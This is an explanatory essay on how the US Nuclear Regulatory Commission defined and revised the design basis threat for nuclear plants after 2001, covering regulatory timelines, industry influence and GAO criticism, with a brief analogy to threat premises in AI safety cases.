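# Revising the design basis threat in nuclear security, and what it teaches about updating AI threat assumptions

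## What is a design basis threat?

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attacker that a nuclear facility's protection must be able to defeat. It covers the attacker's general type and capabilities, including training, tactics, weapons, vehicles and any help from insiders. Governments write DBTs for power reactors and for plants that handle weapons-usable material, and the companies running those sites choose their barriers, alarms and guard forces to match. The name comes from engineering, where a structure's "design basis" is the set of conditions it must withstand, such as a flood of a given height.

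In the United States, the DBT is set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, each company that holds an NRC licence to run a facility (a licensee) must protect it against radiological sabotage, theft of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), or both. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) defines radiological sabotage as a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Theft matters because the thief could use the material in a nuclear weapon.

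The NRC therefore keeps two DBTs, one for sabotage and one for theft. The Code of Federal Regulations describes both in general terms under *Purpose and scope*. The July 2026 text includes well-trained attackers with inside help, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. More specific details, such as particular weapons, are in documents that the NRC withholds from the public.

The DBT has legal force because it is tied to adequate protection, the level of safety and security that US law requires of every licensed plant regardless of cost. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule that rewrote both descriptions, presented the change as redefining the security required for adequate protection. So when the NRC revises its description of the attacker, it also changes what a plant must do to comply with the law.

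### The assessment, the DBT and the remainder

Discussions of nuclear security often blur the DBT with the threat assessment behind it, and lose sight of the attacks that fall outside it.

A threat assessment is an analysis of what attackers exist and what they can do. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a non-binding 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how to make one. Officials collect reports from intelligence services, police, customs, operators and past incidents, judge how credible each report is, and describe the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible attackers. They should include credible capabilities that no attacker has yet shown. At this stage, they do not write attack scenarios or consider what a plant could be expected to stop.

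Officials derive the DBT from the threat assessment through a series of decisions. They drop the attackers who could not cause unacceptable harm and, more cautiously, those who seem to have no wish to. They sort the rest into types, making sure that each type combines features that could realistically occur together, because combining every group's most extreme features would not describe any real attacker. Then they adjust the result for policy. They may add capability to make up for limited intelligence, weigh the cost of protection against the harm it would prevent, and consider public confidence and the division of labour between the state and the operator. According to the IAEA, caution is likely to raise the assumed capabilities, while cost–benefit considerations might lower them. Finally, officials adapt the description to particular facilities and settle the text.

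Two governments with identical intelligence could therefore set different DBTs. A government can also change its DBT because it has changed its mind about cost or caution, even if attackers are the same as before. Most of the trouble comes when attackers change and the DBT isn't updated.

A beyond-DBT threat is one that the assessment found credible but that is more severe than the DBT, so the operator does not have to defeat it alone. In the IAEA's scheme, the state sets a level of capability above which it takes the main responsibility, though the operator may still help to repel the attack or limit the damage. The NRC put attack from the air in this category in 2007, reasoning that stopping an aircraft takes military weapons and is therefore not the licensee's job. It evidently still thought such an attack possible, because it required licensees to prepare measures that would limit the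 effects of a strike.

Suppose that assessors rate attackers from 1 to 10 and judge those up to 8 to be credible, and that the regulator sets the DBT at 6. The licensee must defeat attackers rated up to 6, and the state is responsible for those rated 7 and 8. If new intelligence raises the highest credible rating to 9, the state becomes responsible for those attackers too, but the licensee's duty stays the same unless the regulator raises the DBT, say to 7.

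CRS describes a DBT as specifying the "maximum severity" of the attacks that a plant's security force must be able to repel. This is a limit on what the force must defend against, not a forecast of the worst that could happen. The NRC wrote in 2007 that it did not intend its DBTs as worst cases, and described them as features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". Its 2003 announcement of an earlier revision used the phrase "largest reasonable threat". Both phrases define the threat partly by what a private guard force can do. That may be a fair limit on a company's duty, but it is not evidence of what attackers can do.

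### How a plant can fall short without changing

Saying that a nuclear plant is adequately protected against attack means that it can defeat a particular attacker, the one described in the design basis threat (DBT). If the regulator revises the DBT to describe a more capable attacker, the claim can immediately become false, even though the plant's fences, alarms and guards haven't changed.

This is possible because officials ignore a facility's existing security measures when they judge what an attacker could do. The IAEA tells them not to drop an attacker from the DBT just because those measures would defeat it. T and the plant can therefore change independently.

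Security engineers have a standard formula for the relation between the two. Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course of Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, gives it as

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

Interruption means that enough guards arrive before the attackers have finished, forcing them to stop and respond. Neutralization means that the guards then defeat the attackers, who surrender, flee, or are captured or killed. The probability of neutralization assumes that interruption has already happened, so it can be multiplied by the probability of interruption. A plant with excellent alarms but weak guards therefore scores badly, as does one whose excellent guards arrive late.

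The probability of interruption depends on time as much as on sensors, because an alarm is useful only if the guards can arrive before the attackers finish. Matter defines the critical detection point as the last place on the attackers' route where an alarm would still give the guards enough time, and the probability of interruption as the cumulative chance of detecting the attackers at or before that point.

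The numbers in this example are invented. A route has three detectors, which work independently and catch an intruder with probabilities of 1/2, 7/10 and 2/3. The guards need five minutes to respond. The old attacker needs six more minutes after passing the last detector, so an alarm at any of the three comes in time. The chance that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.333, or 0.05, so the probability of interruption is 0.95. If the guards then win nine times in ten, the system's effectiveness is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The required level is 0.80, so the plant passes.

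The regulator now revises the design basis threat to assume a better-trained attacker who needs only four minutes to finish after passing the last detector. An alarm from that detector would come too late for the guards to interrupt the attack, so only the first two detectors count. The chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, so the probability of interruption drops to 0.85 even though the sensors haven't changed. The guards' chance of beating the attacker once they arrive also falls, to 0.60.

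| Invented figures | Interruption | Neutralization | Effectiveness | Required level of 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old attacker | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | Met |
| Revised attacker | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 | Missed |

The product also gives a rough estimate of the improvement needed. Perfect interruption would raise the score only to 0.60, so better alarms alone cannot bring it back to 0.80. If interruption stays at 0.85, the guards must win about 94 times in 100 to reach 0.80, which is more often than they won against the old attacker.

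The formula applies to one route at a time. Matter rates the whole facility by its worst route, so a revised attacker may lower the score on a known weak route or create a new weak route. Both probabilities must also refer to the same attack. The course multiplied an interruption figure from one simple model by a neutralization figure from another only because time was short, and Matter's slides call this method "now-discredited". In practice, analysts develop a route into a complete scenario and then simulate it. The invented figures above show the logic of a revision but would be a poor way to rate a real plant. The NRC's public rule requires licensees to defend against the DBT with "high assurance" and contains no number like 0.80.

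The most direct test of that claim is a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack in which a team playing the DBT adversary tries to get past the plant's guards and simulate damage to key safety equipment. If the guards stop the team, that is evidence that they could stop the attacker the team was playing, but much weaker evidence that they could stop a stronger one.

### Why regulators fix an attacker at all

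Requiring plants to be secure against any possible attacker, instead of a fixed one, would set a standard that none could meet, because any plant would fail against a large enough imagined force. When people asked for protection against every conceivable attack, the NRC replied that there is "no theoretical limit" to the attacks one can conceive. An operator can show that it has done enough only if there is an agreed attacker, which also makes it easier for a regulator to show when the operator has fallen short.

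A regulator could also prescribe specific measures, such as a type of fence or a number of guards. The IAEA considers this approach legitimate, especially where an attack would do less harm, and the regulator need not share threat information with operators. But sites with different layouts and equipment must then follow the same list. A DBT instead sets the result that security must achieve and lets operators work out how to achieve it. The NRC describes its DBTs as performance-based requirements that let each licensee design a defence for its particular site, subject to NRC approval of the resulting plans. The IAEA adds that a DBT directs money towards specific threats, gives evaluators a baseline, and makes clear where the operator's responsibility ends. It also requires more competence from both parties, since the regulator must define a good DBT and the operator must design against it.

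All of these benefits depend on the definition of the attacker staying the same for a while. A licensee's commitments to build barriers and to recruit and train guards last for years, and it cannot budget for them if the definition changes every month. Testing also needs a stable definition, because if the mock attackers grew stronger from one exercise to the next, nobody could tell whether a bad result meant that the guards had got worse.

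A DBT becomes outdated as threats change. The IAEA warns that, because intelligence is also limited, systems designed only for currently known threats might not be effective against future ones. Until the regulator revises the DBT to reflect attackers' new capabilities, a plant can comply fully with its rules and still be vulnerable to an attack that officials would want it to defeat.

Defining a fixed attacker can also limit protection to what that attacker makes necessary. The IAEA advises ignoring existing security when drafting a DBT, because an operator might later remove a measure that isn't needed against any attacker in the DBT. A company under pressure to cut costs has little reason to keep paying for protection that no rule requires, even if it might prove useful.

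Regulators can reduce both problems by building in a margin, which means describing a somewhat more capable attacker in the DBT than the current threat assessment supports. The IAEA suggests considering this particularly for new facilities, where extra protection may cost less to design in than to add once the plant is running. But the margin costs money now, the attacker it guards against may never come, and nobody can be sure in advance that it is wide enough. Regulators may also need to act immediately on new or emerging threats, before they revise the DBT, as the IAEA's summary page *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* notes.

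Arguments about the safety of AI systems can have the same structure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It may rest on threat premises, which are statements about attackers that must be true for the conclusion to hold. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to run because outsiders cannot steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. This argument assumes something about which outsiders will try and how skilled they are. If a criminal group gains abilities that the developer had expected only of a state, the premise is false and the conclusion loses its support, even though the weights, servers and security staff have not changed.

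## How did the US assumed attacker change after 2001?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC took about nineteen months to replace the assumed attacker that American nuclear plants had to be ready to defeat, and five and a half years to put a general description of the new one into its public regulations. In the meantime it relied on advisories and orders, which are quicker to issue because they skip steps that a regulation requires.

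### The attacker before 2001

Accounts date the first American DBT to either 1977 or 1979, and CRS says only that it dates from the late 1970s. The two years refer to different NRC actions. In February 1977, the NRC issued its security rule for power reactors, section 73.55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which described the saboteurs a plant had to stop. In November 1979, it put separate descriptions of saboteurs and thieves into section 73.1, where these two DBTs remain. The NRC also dates its regular threat reviews, which it conducts with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, to 1979.

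The early DBTs described a small armed group, possibly helped by an insider, not a foreign army. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had ruled that plants need not defend against an "enemy of the United States". The commission made the rule in response to fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. According to CRS, the NRC meant its first DBT to be consistent with that rule.

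In February 1993 an intruder drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and less than three weeks later terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. In August 1994, about seventeen months after the bombing, the NRC used its ordinary rulemaking process to add to the sabotage DBT a vehicle that attackers might use for transport or as a bomb.

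### Advisories and the interim order

Immediately after the September 2001 attacks, the NRC advised power plants and other key nuclear facilities to go to their highest level of security, and they promptly did so. It then sent advisories recommending specific measures, and its security experts audited what the plants had done.

Advisories are not binding. In *Issuance of Order for Interim Safeguards and Security Compensatory Measures*, a letter to plants, Collins, the head of the NRC's reactor office, acknowledged that they had added security voluntarily. The order that came with the letter, dated 25 February 2002, made added security mandatory by changing the licence terms of all 104 commercial power reactors.

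In its *Order Modifying Licenses*, the NRC wrote that the plants' responses to the advisories had been adequate, but that the high threat had lasted longer than it expected. It wanted the security measures to be consistent across plants and to stay in place. When money is short, a company can loosen security that it tightened only on advice, but it has to meet a licence condition until the NRC lifts it.

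Licensees had to begin work at once and finish by 31 August 2002. They had twenty days to submit a schedule and to tell the NRC if they could not meet a requirement, did not need it at their site, or thought it would make the plant less safe to operate. The measures are in an attachment that the NRC has not released because it contains Safeguards Information, a legally protected category of unclassified security information.

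The interim order required plants to take security measures but left the public DBT in section 73.1 unchanged. This let the NRC act before it had decided how strong an attacker private guards should have to defeat. But a list of measures doesn't show how capable an attacker they could stop.

### The new DBT takes effect by order

On 7 January 2003, the NRC issued another order tightening the rules on access to plants. On 29 April 2003, it issued three more for power reactors, which limited security officers' working hours, raised guard training standards and revised the DBT. The same day, it imposed the new DBT on fuel plants holding weapons-usable material.

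The DBT order for reactors, printed in the Federal Register (2003), replaced the attacker described in section 73.1 with one described in another unreleased attachment. Licensees had to submit revised plans for physical security, attack response and guard training by 29 April 2004, and fully implement them by 29 October 2004.

The order revising the DBT took effect on the day the NRC issued it, a year and a half before the 29 October 2004 deadline for full compliance. *Nuclear Power Plants*, a short CRS report (Holt and Andrews 2006), gives the deadline as the date the revised DBT took effect.

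The NRC finished reviewing and approving the revised plans on 29 October 2004, which was also the deadline for plants to implement them (NRC, 2009). Unless every other approval had come much earlier, some licensees must have been building barriers and training guards before they knew whether the agency would accept their plans.

During those eighteen months, a plant could meet the order's timetable and still be unable to defeat the new attacker. To cover this period, the NRC kept the interim measures of 2002 in force. It would consider relaxing them only after it had approved a plant's new plans and the plant had fully implemented them. Outsiders cannot judge how well these measures protected plants in the meantime, because the measures and the new attacker's detailed capabilities are secret.

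When the NRC announced the order, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizen group critical of the agency's security rules, complained that a year and a half had passed since the attacks. It also objected that the NRC was keeping every detail of the new DBT secret, although much of the old one was in the Code of Federal Regulations. The old text stayed in the Code for almost four more years, so someone who looked up section 73.1 in 2004 would have read about an attacker that no longer set the standard for any operating power reactor.

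### What changed in the published description

The NRC had always intended to replace its emergency orders with permanent regulations. The Energy Policy Act, which became law on 8 August 2005, required the agency to do this for the DBT and listed factors to consider. The NRC published a proposed rule on 7 November 2005 and the final rule on 19 March 2007. The final rule took effect on 18 April 2007.

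The NRC set out the old and new wording paragraph by paragraph. The "before" columns below show the public text just before the 2007 change, not the secret DBT that had been binding since 2003.

| Attribute | Sabotage DBT, before | Theft DBT, before | Both DBTs, from April 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups and entry points | "Several persons"; no mention of separate groups or entry points | A "small group" able to operate as two or more teams | One group at one entry point; several groups at several points; groups together with individuals; or individuals at separate points |
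| Willingness to kill or die | "Dedicated", with nothing more specific | Same | Willing to "kill or be killed" |
| Knowledge of the plant | Not stated for the outside attackers | Same | Enough to identify the equipment or locations needed for the attack to succeed |
| Inside help for an outside attack | May include a knowledgeable individual, in a passive role, an active role or both | Same | Knowledgeable help, passive, active or both, with no reference to a single individual |
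| Threat from within | An insider, who may be any employee | An individual, who may be any employee, or a conspiracy between individuals | "An internal threat" |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | Same | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
| Vehicles carrying attackers | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land vehicles | Land and water vehicles |
| Land vehicle bomb | A four-wheel-drive vehicle bomb, with no mention of a combined assault | None | Any land vehicle bomb, which attackers may combine with an assault |
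| Waterborne vehicle bomb | None | None | Included; attackers may combine it with an assault |
| Cyber attack | Not stated | Not stated | Included |

Some of these changes were bigger on paper than in practice. The NRC wrote that it had assumed attackers were willing to die since its first DBTs, so the phrase "kill or be killed" made an old assumption explicit. Yet elsewhere in the same notice, it listed an increased willingness to kill or be killed among the revisions prompted by September 2001. The secret guidance may have changed more than the underlying assumption did, but this isn't clear from the notice. The old text also already included active help from an insider.

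The ability to attack in several groups was new to the sabotage DBT. The public text had previously required plants to consider multiple teams only for theft. The NRC first proposed an attacker able to operate "as one or more teams", but critics replied that a company could satisfy those words by preparing for a single team. They cited a 2005 decision in which an NRC licensing board had found similar wording ambiguous. The final text lists the modes of attack separately and requires a defence against each, so a plant must be prepared whether attackers come as one large group or several small ones.

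Other edits removed limits. The NRC changed "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons to "including", which made those weapons an example rather than an upper limit. It also removed the reference to one knowledgeable individual, along with "several persons" and "small group", which it considered too subjective to be useful. The theft DBT no longer explicitly mentions a conspiracy, although "an internal threat" is broad enough to cover one. The NRC said it wanted flexibility, and it can now assume more insiders or heavier weapons without amending the regulation. However, readers of the regulation learn less about where the limits are.

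Research and test reactors remained exempt from both revised DBTs, including those with enough highly enriched uranium for the top security category. The NRC considered their risk relatively low and kept them under separate protection requirements.

### What the orders fixed and the regulation leaves out

The public regulation doesn't give the number of attackers, the size of a vehicle bomb or the exact weapons and ammunition. It included the general attributes from the 2003 orders, and the NRC put the specific details in adversary characteristics documents. Some of these contain Safeguards Information and some are classified, and only people with clearance who need the information for their work may see them.

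These details can matter more to a plant than the published attributes do. In an invented example, attacking forces of five and fifteen people could both match every line in the last column of the table, but guards able to stop the first force might lose badly to the second. The table therefore shows which kinds of attack the NRC added, but not how much stronger the assumed attacker became.

The public text also doesn't reveal how the saboteur differs from the thief. The NRC gave the two DBTs the same legal requirements and described the differences in how licensees should meet them only in the restricted documents. Before 2007, readers could at least see that the assumed thieves worked in teams and that the saboteurs had a vehicle bomb.

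In the NRC's view, the regulation contains everything a licensee must legally comply with, while the restricted documents are guidance and not enforceable on their own. This lets the agency update the guidance without another public rulemaking when a threat review shows that attackers have acquired a new capability, as long as the change fits within the regulation's wording. Industry commenters objected that the details in the restricted documents drive the design of a plant's defences, and wanted those details incorporated into the rule by reference. The NRC refused, partly because this might have exposed the details to public disclosure, but it agreed to document its reasons for any future change to them.

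### The 2009 rule changed the defences

The NRC's power reactor security rule, published on 27 March 2009, kept the same assumed attacker but changed what plants had to do to defend against it. It took effect on 26 May 2009, and existing reactors had until 31 March 2010 to comply. Much of the rule turned the post-2001 orders on access, training and physical security into regulations. It also required plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion, a requirement that came from the 2002 interim order. Plants also had to check that changes made for security did not harm safety, and vice versa.

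Some of the new requirements went further than the earlier orders. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked why the NRC had not imposed them in 2003 if they were needed against the increased threat. The NRC answered in its *Integrated Comment Responses Supporting Final Rule* (2008) that it had written the first orders quickly and in extraordinarily difficult circumstances, and had since learned from carrying them out, reviewing plants' plans, inspecting sites and watching mock attacks. It agreed with another commenter that a changing threat was not the basis for the new requirements. A regulator can therefore learn from tests that defences need improvement, even when its view of the attacker has not changed.

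The NRC added cyber attack to its security requirements in stages. In February 2002, the interim order required plants to consider and address their cyber vulnerabilities. The DBT orders of April 2003 mentioned the threat, and plants later received a self-assessment method. The 2005 proposal did not name cyber attack as part of the DBT. The final 2007 rule did, after a commenter asked for it and the Energy Policy Act had required the NRC to consider it. The 2009 rule required each operating plant to submit a cyber security plan for approval within 180 days of the rule's effective date, or by 22 November 2009. This deadline fell seven years and nine months after the interim order, the first binding instruction on the subject.

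### How quickly the NRC acted

| Step | Date | Time since 11 September 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First binding measures, by interim order | 25 February 2002 | 5 months |
| Deadline for completing those measures | 31 August 2002 | 11 months |
| Revised DBT, by order | 29 April 2003 | 1 year 7 months |
| Deadline for full compliance with the revised DBT | 29 October 2004 | 3 years 1 month |
| Revised DBT in a published final rule | 19 March 2007 | 5 years 6 months |
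| Power reactor security rule | 27 March 2009 | 7 years 6 months |

The NRC took nineteen completed months to settle on the new assumed attacker, then gave plants eighteen to prepare for it. Legal procedure can explain little of the first period, because an order can take effect on the day it is signed. The agency spent the time reviewing intelligence and its own security programme, consulting other parts of government and the industry, and deciding what to ask of private guards. In 1994 it had completed a full public rulemaking in less time, but adding vehicles to the threat was a much narrower decision than revising the whole description of the attacker.

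The NRC can issue an advisory the same day because it skips almost all the usual steps, including public comment and a hearing. However, companies have no legal obligation to follow it. This worked in 2001, when companies had every reason to cooperate, but it would be a poor basis for years of expensive protection.

An order is binding without prior public debate, so objections come afterwards. Licensees and other people affected had twenty days to request a hearing on the 2002 order and thirty-five days for the DBT order. A request did not suspend either order, so a licensee had to comply while it argued its case. The exception was if it persuaded a presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect on the ground that the NRC had acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

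An order also binds only the licensees it names. A company that built a reactor in 2010 would not have been named in 2003, so the NRC would have needed another order or a rule to hold it to the same DBT. A rule applies to a whole class of plants, including future ones, which is a large part of what the NRC gained by writing one.

Rulemaking took time because the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make regulations, required the NRC to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them. The NRC therefore could not simply copy its emergency orders into the Code. The DBT proposal drew 919 comments, and the final rule came sixteen months after it. The main change to the text was to add cyber attack, and the NRC also clarified the wording about groups. The 2009 rule took even longer, twenty-nine months from the proposal, partly because the NRC twice extended the comment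 period and later published a supplementary proposal.

The NRC issued even the 2007 rule without the analysis that US regulations normally require before a backfit, which is a new requirement on a plant that already has its licence. It relied on an exception for rules that redefine adequate protection.

The NRC expected the 2007 rule to require no technical changes at existing plants, because licensees had been under the orders for almost four years and had already revised their defences. They might have to update some references in their security plans. October 2004 therefore matters more than March 2007 for the plants' actual protection, although the later date is easier to find in the regulations.

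The NRC also appears to have kept adjusting its assumed attacker while the rulemaking was under way. Its official list, *Security Orders*, includes an order to power plants dated 20 March 2006, a year before the final rule, under the heading "Updated Adversary Characteristic". The order's contents are not public, so this inference rests on the heading alone.

The commissioners have a quick way to revise the assumed attacker, but they don't always use it. In January 2009 they rejected a staff proposal to add attacker capabilities to the classified part of the DBT, according to news reports cited by CRS. The vote was two to two, with one of the commission's five seats vacant.

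## Who decided which attacks plants must defeat?

The NRC's commissioners decide by majority vote. They turned down their threat staff in the tied vote of January 2009, as they had in April 2003, when they approved the post-2001 DBT but removed two weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant. The staff had already dropped several other weapons after the nuclear industry objected to them.

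The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced these changes in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a separate report from the CRS one of the same name. Its auditors compared the old DBT, the draft the NRC circulated in January 2003, the staff's final recommendations that April, and the version the commissioners approved. They also read the voting record and interviewed three of the four commissioners who took part. They could therefore see what was removed at each stage, but their public report doesn't name the weapons or give the number of attackers.

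### How the staff screened the intelligence

The NRC relies on other agencies to gather intelligence. Its threat assessment staff search those agencies' reports and databases for mentions of nuclear plants and for new abilities that terrorists have acquired anywhere in the world. They normally report to the commissioners twice a year.

In 1999 the staff began writing criteria for deciding whether to recommend a weapon, tactic or other capability for the DBT. The first screen removes capabilities that the DBT already covers and those that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For whatever is left, the staff ask:

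- who has used it, and whether they operate in the United States or only abroad
- whether they used it in a stable country or in the middle of a civil war
- how often it has appeared, and how easily someone could buy it
- what they used it against, how and why.

The question about stability reflects the NRC's view that terrorists preparing an attack in the United States would find it harder to stay hidden and supply themselves than insurgents in a war zone would. The question about targets separates attacks on sites guarded like a nuclear plant from attacks on less protected sites, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in October 2002.

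GAO called this process generally logical and well defined, but the staff had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants to work with. To set the number of attackers, they looked at the size of terrorist cells worldwide and chose a figure within the range of most of them. They considered a larger force but rejected it, reasoning that the authorities would be more likely to discover a bigger cell before it struck.

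The disagreement over how to count the attackers of September 2001 shows how much judgement went into that number. Several commenters on the 2007 rule wanted plants to prepare for nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers. The NRC replied that the US government's annual terrorism report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, whereas the FBI had counted one act by four teams. The first description suggests groups of four or five, and the second suggests a force of nineteen. The NRC staff concluded that several cells would not necessarily converge on a single plant. They also statistically analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare large ones. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting the NRC's number, but they stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was.

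### What changed after the industry saw the draft

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft DBT to licensees, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), other federal agencies and the affected states. They asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, what the defences would cost and how long they would take to put in place. As the answers came in, the same staff kept analysing intelligence and editing the draft.

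NEI objected to the size of the vehicle bomb in the draft, to several of the weapons, and to an insider who takes an active part in violence. It argued that terrorists were unlikely to use so large a bomb, that the authorities would probably detect one, and that some sites lacked the land for the barriers it would require. NEI proposed a smaller bomb that it considered reasonable, and the staff adopted that size. They explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that including it would not be reasonable or practical.

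NEI estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also argued that these weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States", which plants did not have to defend against. The staff removed some of the weapons, reasoning that terrorists had seldom used them in such attacks. They kept one that NEI had opposed, because terrorists had used it widely since the 1970s. They also kept the violent insider, although NEI wrote that it could find no cost-effective defence. NEI estimated the cost per site at $2 million to $8 million for equipment and another $5 million a year for personnel.

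| Attribute | Staff, after industry comments | Commissioners, April 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attackers | Recommended an increase | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Recommended an increase, but a smaller one than in the draft | Accepted |
| Weapons | Recommended a longer list than before, without several in the draft | Removed two more |
| Active insider | Kept | Kept, but let plants use employee screening to reduce the likelihood |
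| Weight each attacker carries | Recommended a maximum | Lowered it |

NRC officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. But GAO concluded that the staff had made changes the industry recommended "even though the intelligence information had not changed". It found that the process had created an opportunity for undue influence and the appearance of it, but did not claim to have proved that any occurred.

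The cut to the vehicle bomb has several possible explanations. NEI may have had a good point about how rarely such bombs appear, its point about land may have persuaded the staff, or the staff may have reached the same figure independently. An outsider can't tell which is right, because the people weighing the intelligence were hearing the industry's objections during the same weeks.

### The commissioners voted without written criteria

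The staff's April paper gave the commissioners an updated threat assessment, a summary of comments, and NEI's estimates of cost and time. The commissioners accepted most of the recommendations. One commissioner wanted the larger vehicle bomb from the earlier draft, with exemptions for sites without enough land. Three favoured reducing the assumed weight each attacker could carry, partly because a heavy load might slow an attacker down.

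Their removal of the two weapons is harder to explain. According to the staff, one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The staff had kept one of the two over NEI's objection. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing either.

The commissioners gave different reasons in their individual votes. One thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that terrorists had become more likely to use them, but wanted the staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to include both weapons, and told GAO that he favoured one of them because he thought the defence was affordable. When a majority agrees on a result but not on a principle, the staff have little guidance for assessing the next weapon.

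The commissioners seem to have noticed the problem. They directed the NRC's lawyers to prepare a paper for the commissioners' approval on what would make an attack the work of an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis but told GAO it was not a decision paper for the commissioners to approve.

### GAO's two remedies

GAO accepted that the commissioners were entitled to consider the industry's views and what private guards could reasonably do. It wanted them to do so separately from the threat analysis, using criteria that others could review.

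Its first recommendation was that a different NRC office collect comments from the industry and others. The threat staff would then assess attackers without hearing what each defence would cost, and the commissioners would receive both the assessment and the comments. Its second was that the commissioners write down which factors they would use, and how they would weigh them, when deciding whether an attack was too much for private guards or was the work of an enemy of the United States.

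The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It said it had combined analysis and consultation in 2003 to save time after the attacks, and had since returned to its usual practice of analysing first and consulting afterwards. GAO thought this insufficient because threat assessment is continuous, so staff who have heard the objections to one draft will soon be working on the next.

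The NRC replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, and that their votes and memoranda already explained enough. GAO answered that it was asking only for general criteria or definitions. The NRC repeated in the final rule a year later that detailed criteria would unnecessarily limit the commissioners' judgement. By then it had changed the order of its work, which fell short of the first remedy, and was defending the absence of detailed criteria as a deliberate policy.

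The industry also kept some privileged access. At NEI's request, the NRC shared drafts of the restricted guidance with licensees during the comment period on the 2005 proposal. It also gave the drafts to New Jersey and Illinois. The NRC said licensees needed them to plan their defences, and that it had neither received nor considered any private comments on the rule.

### The twelve factors from Congress

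In the 2007 rule, the NRC went one by one through the twelve factors listed in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

| Factor listed by Congress | What the NRC did in 2007 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The events of 11 September 2001 | Cited them as the reason for several changes, but did not accept nineteen as the required number of attackers |
| 2. Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber attack and kept an existing reference to incapacitating agents |
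| 3. Several coordinated teams with many members | Added attacks by multiple groups and kept the number of attackers secret |
| 4. Help from several employees | Removed wording that referred to a single insider |
| 5. Suicide attacks | Stated that attackers are willing to die |
| 6. Attacks by water and air | Added attacks by water and left out attacks by air |
| 7. Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons, added waterborne bombs and kept bomb sizes secret |
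| 8. Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added knowledge of which equipment or locations to attack |
| 9. Fires, especially long ones | Left them out of the DBT and relied on separate orders |
| 10. Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Issued a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| 11. Emergency planning around plants | Left it out of the DBT and pointed to separate improvements in planning and drills |
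| 12. Theft of nuclear material | Kept the separate theft DBT |

Some commenters complained that the NRC had put off really considering the factors until after the public had commented. The agency replied that it had listed all twelve in the proposal and asked for views on them. It also pointed out that Congress had required it only to consider the factors, not to write each one into the rule.

The NRC had plausible reasons for keeping fires, emergency planning and shipments out of a description of the attacker. A fire is something an attack may cause, emergency planning deals with what happens afterwards, and shipments take place away from the plant. Those reasons did not apply to an attack from the air, which attackers could carry out against a plant and which the NRC itself took seriously.

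### Where the operator's duty ends

The older limit on the operator's duty is the 1967 rule on enemies of the United States, now section 50.13 of Title 10. Opponents challenged it over the danger of missile attacks on reactors near Cuba, but a federal appeals court upheld it in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Judge Hall (2009) summarised that court's reasons in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. The earlier court had found no sign that Congress ordered the commission to consider enemy action when judging public safety. It had also approved the commission's practical argument that no one could design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons. On this reasoning, the country's defence forces were the basic safeguard, and the nation as a whole shared the risk.

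Section 50.13 covers foreign governments and any "other person" who is an enemy, so it could be read to include terrorists. The industry relied on that reading in 1994 to argue that plants did not have to prepare for vehicle bombs. The NRC answered that building a vehicle barrier was much more practical than stopping a missile. When the industry cited the rule again when discussing the post-2001 DBT, other commenters asked why al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy. The NRC replied that the DBT describes attackers' capabilities, not their nationality or sponsors. An attack can therefore be beyond the DBT whether or not an enemy of the United States carries it out.

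This left the NRC judging attacks mainly by whether a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against them. The agency noted that the law limited guards' weapons and tactics, and thought it unreasonable to assume an attacker whom guards could stop only with weapons they were not allowed to have. In 2003 the commissioners had also agreed that plants did not need to "defeat" attackers if that meant going on the offensive. Guards had to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment.

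A DBT set in this way depends partly on what the defenders can do. The 2005 Act allowed the NRC to authorise more sophisticated weapons for guards, and the agency acknowledged that better defences might justify assuming a stronger attacker. The DBT could therefore become more demanding because guards had better equipment, even if terrorists were no more capable than before. It could also stay the same while terrorists improved, if guards could not lawfully keep up.

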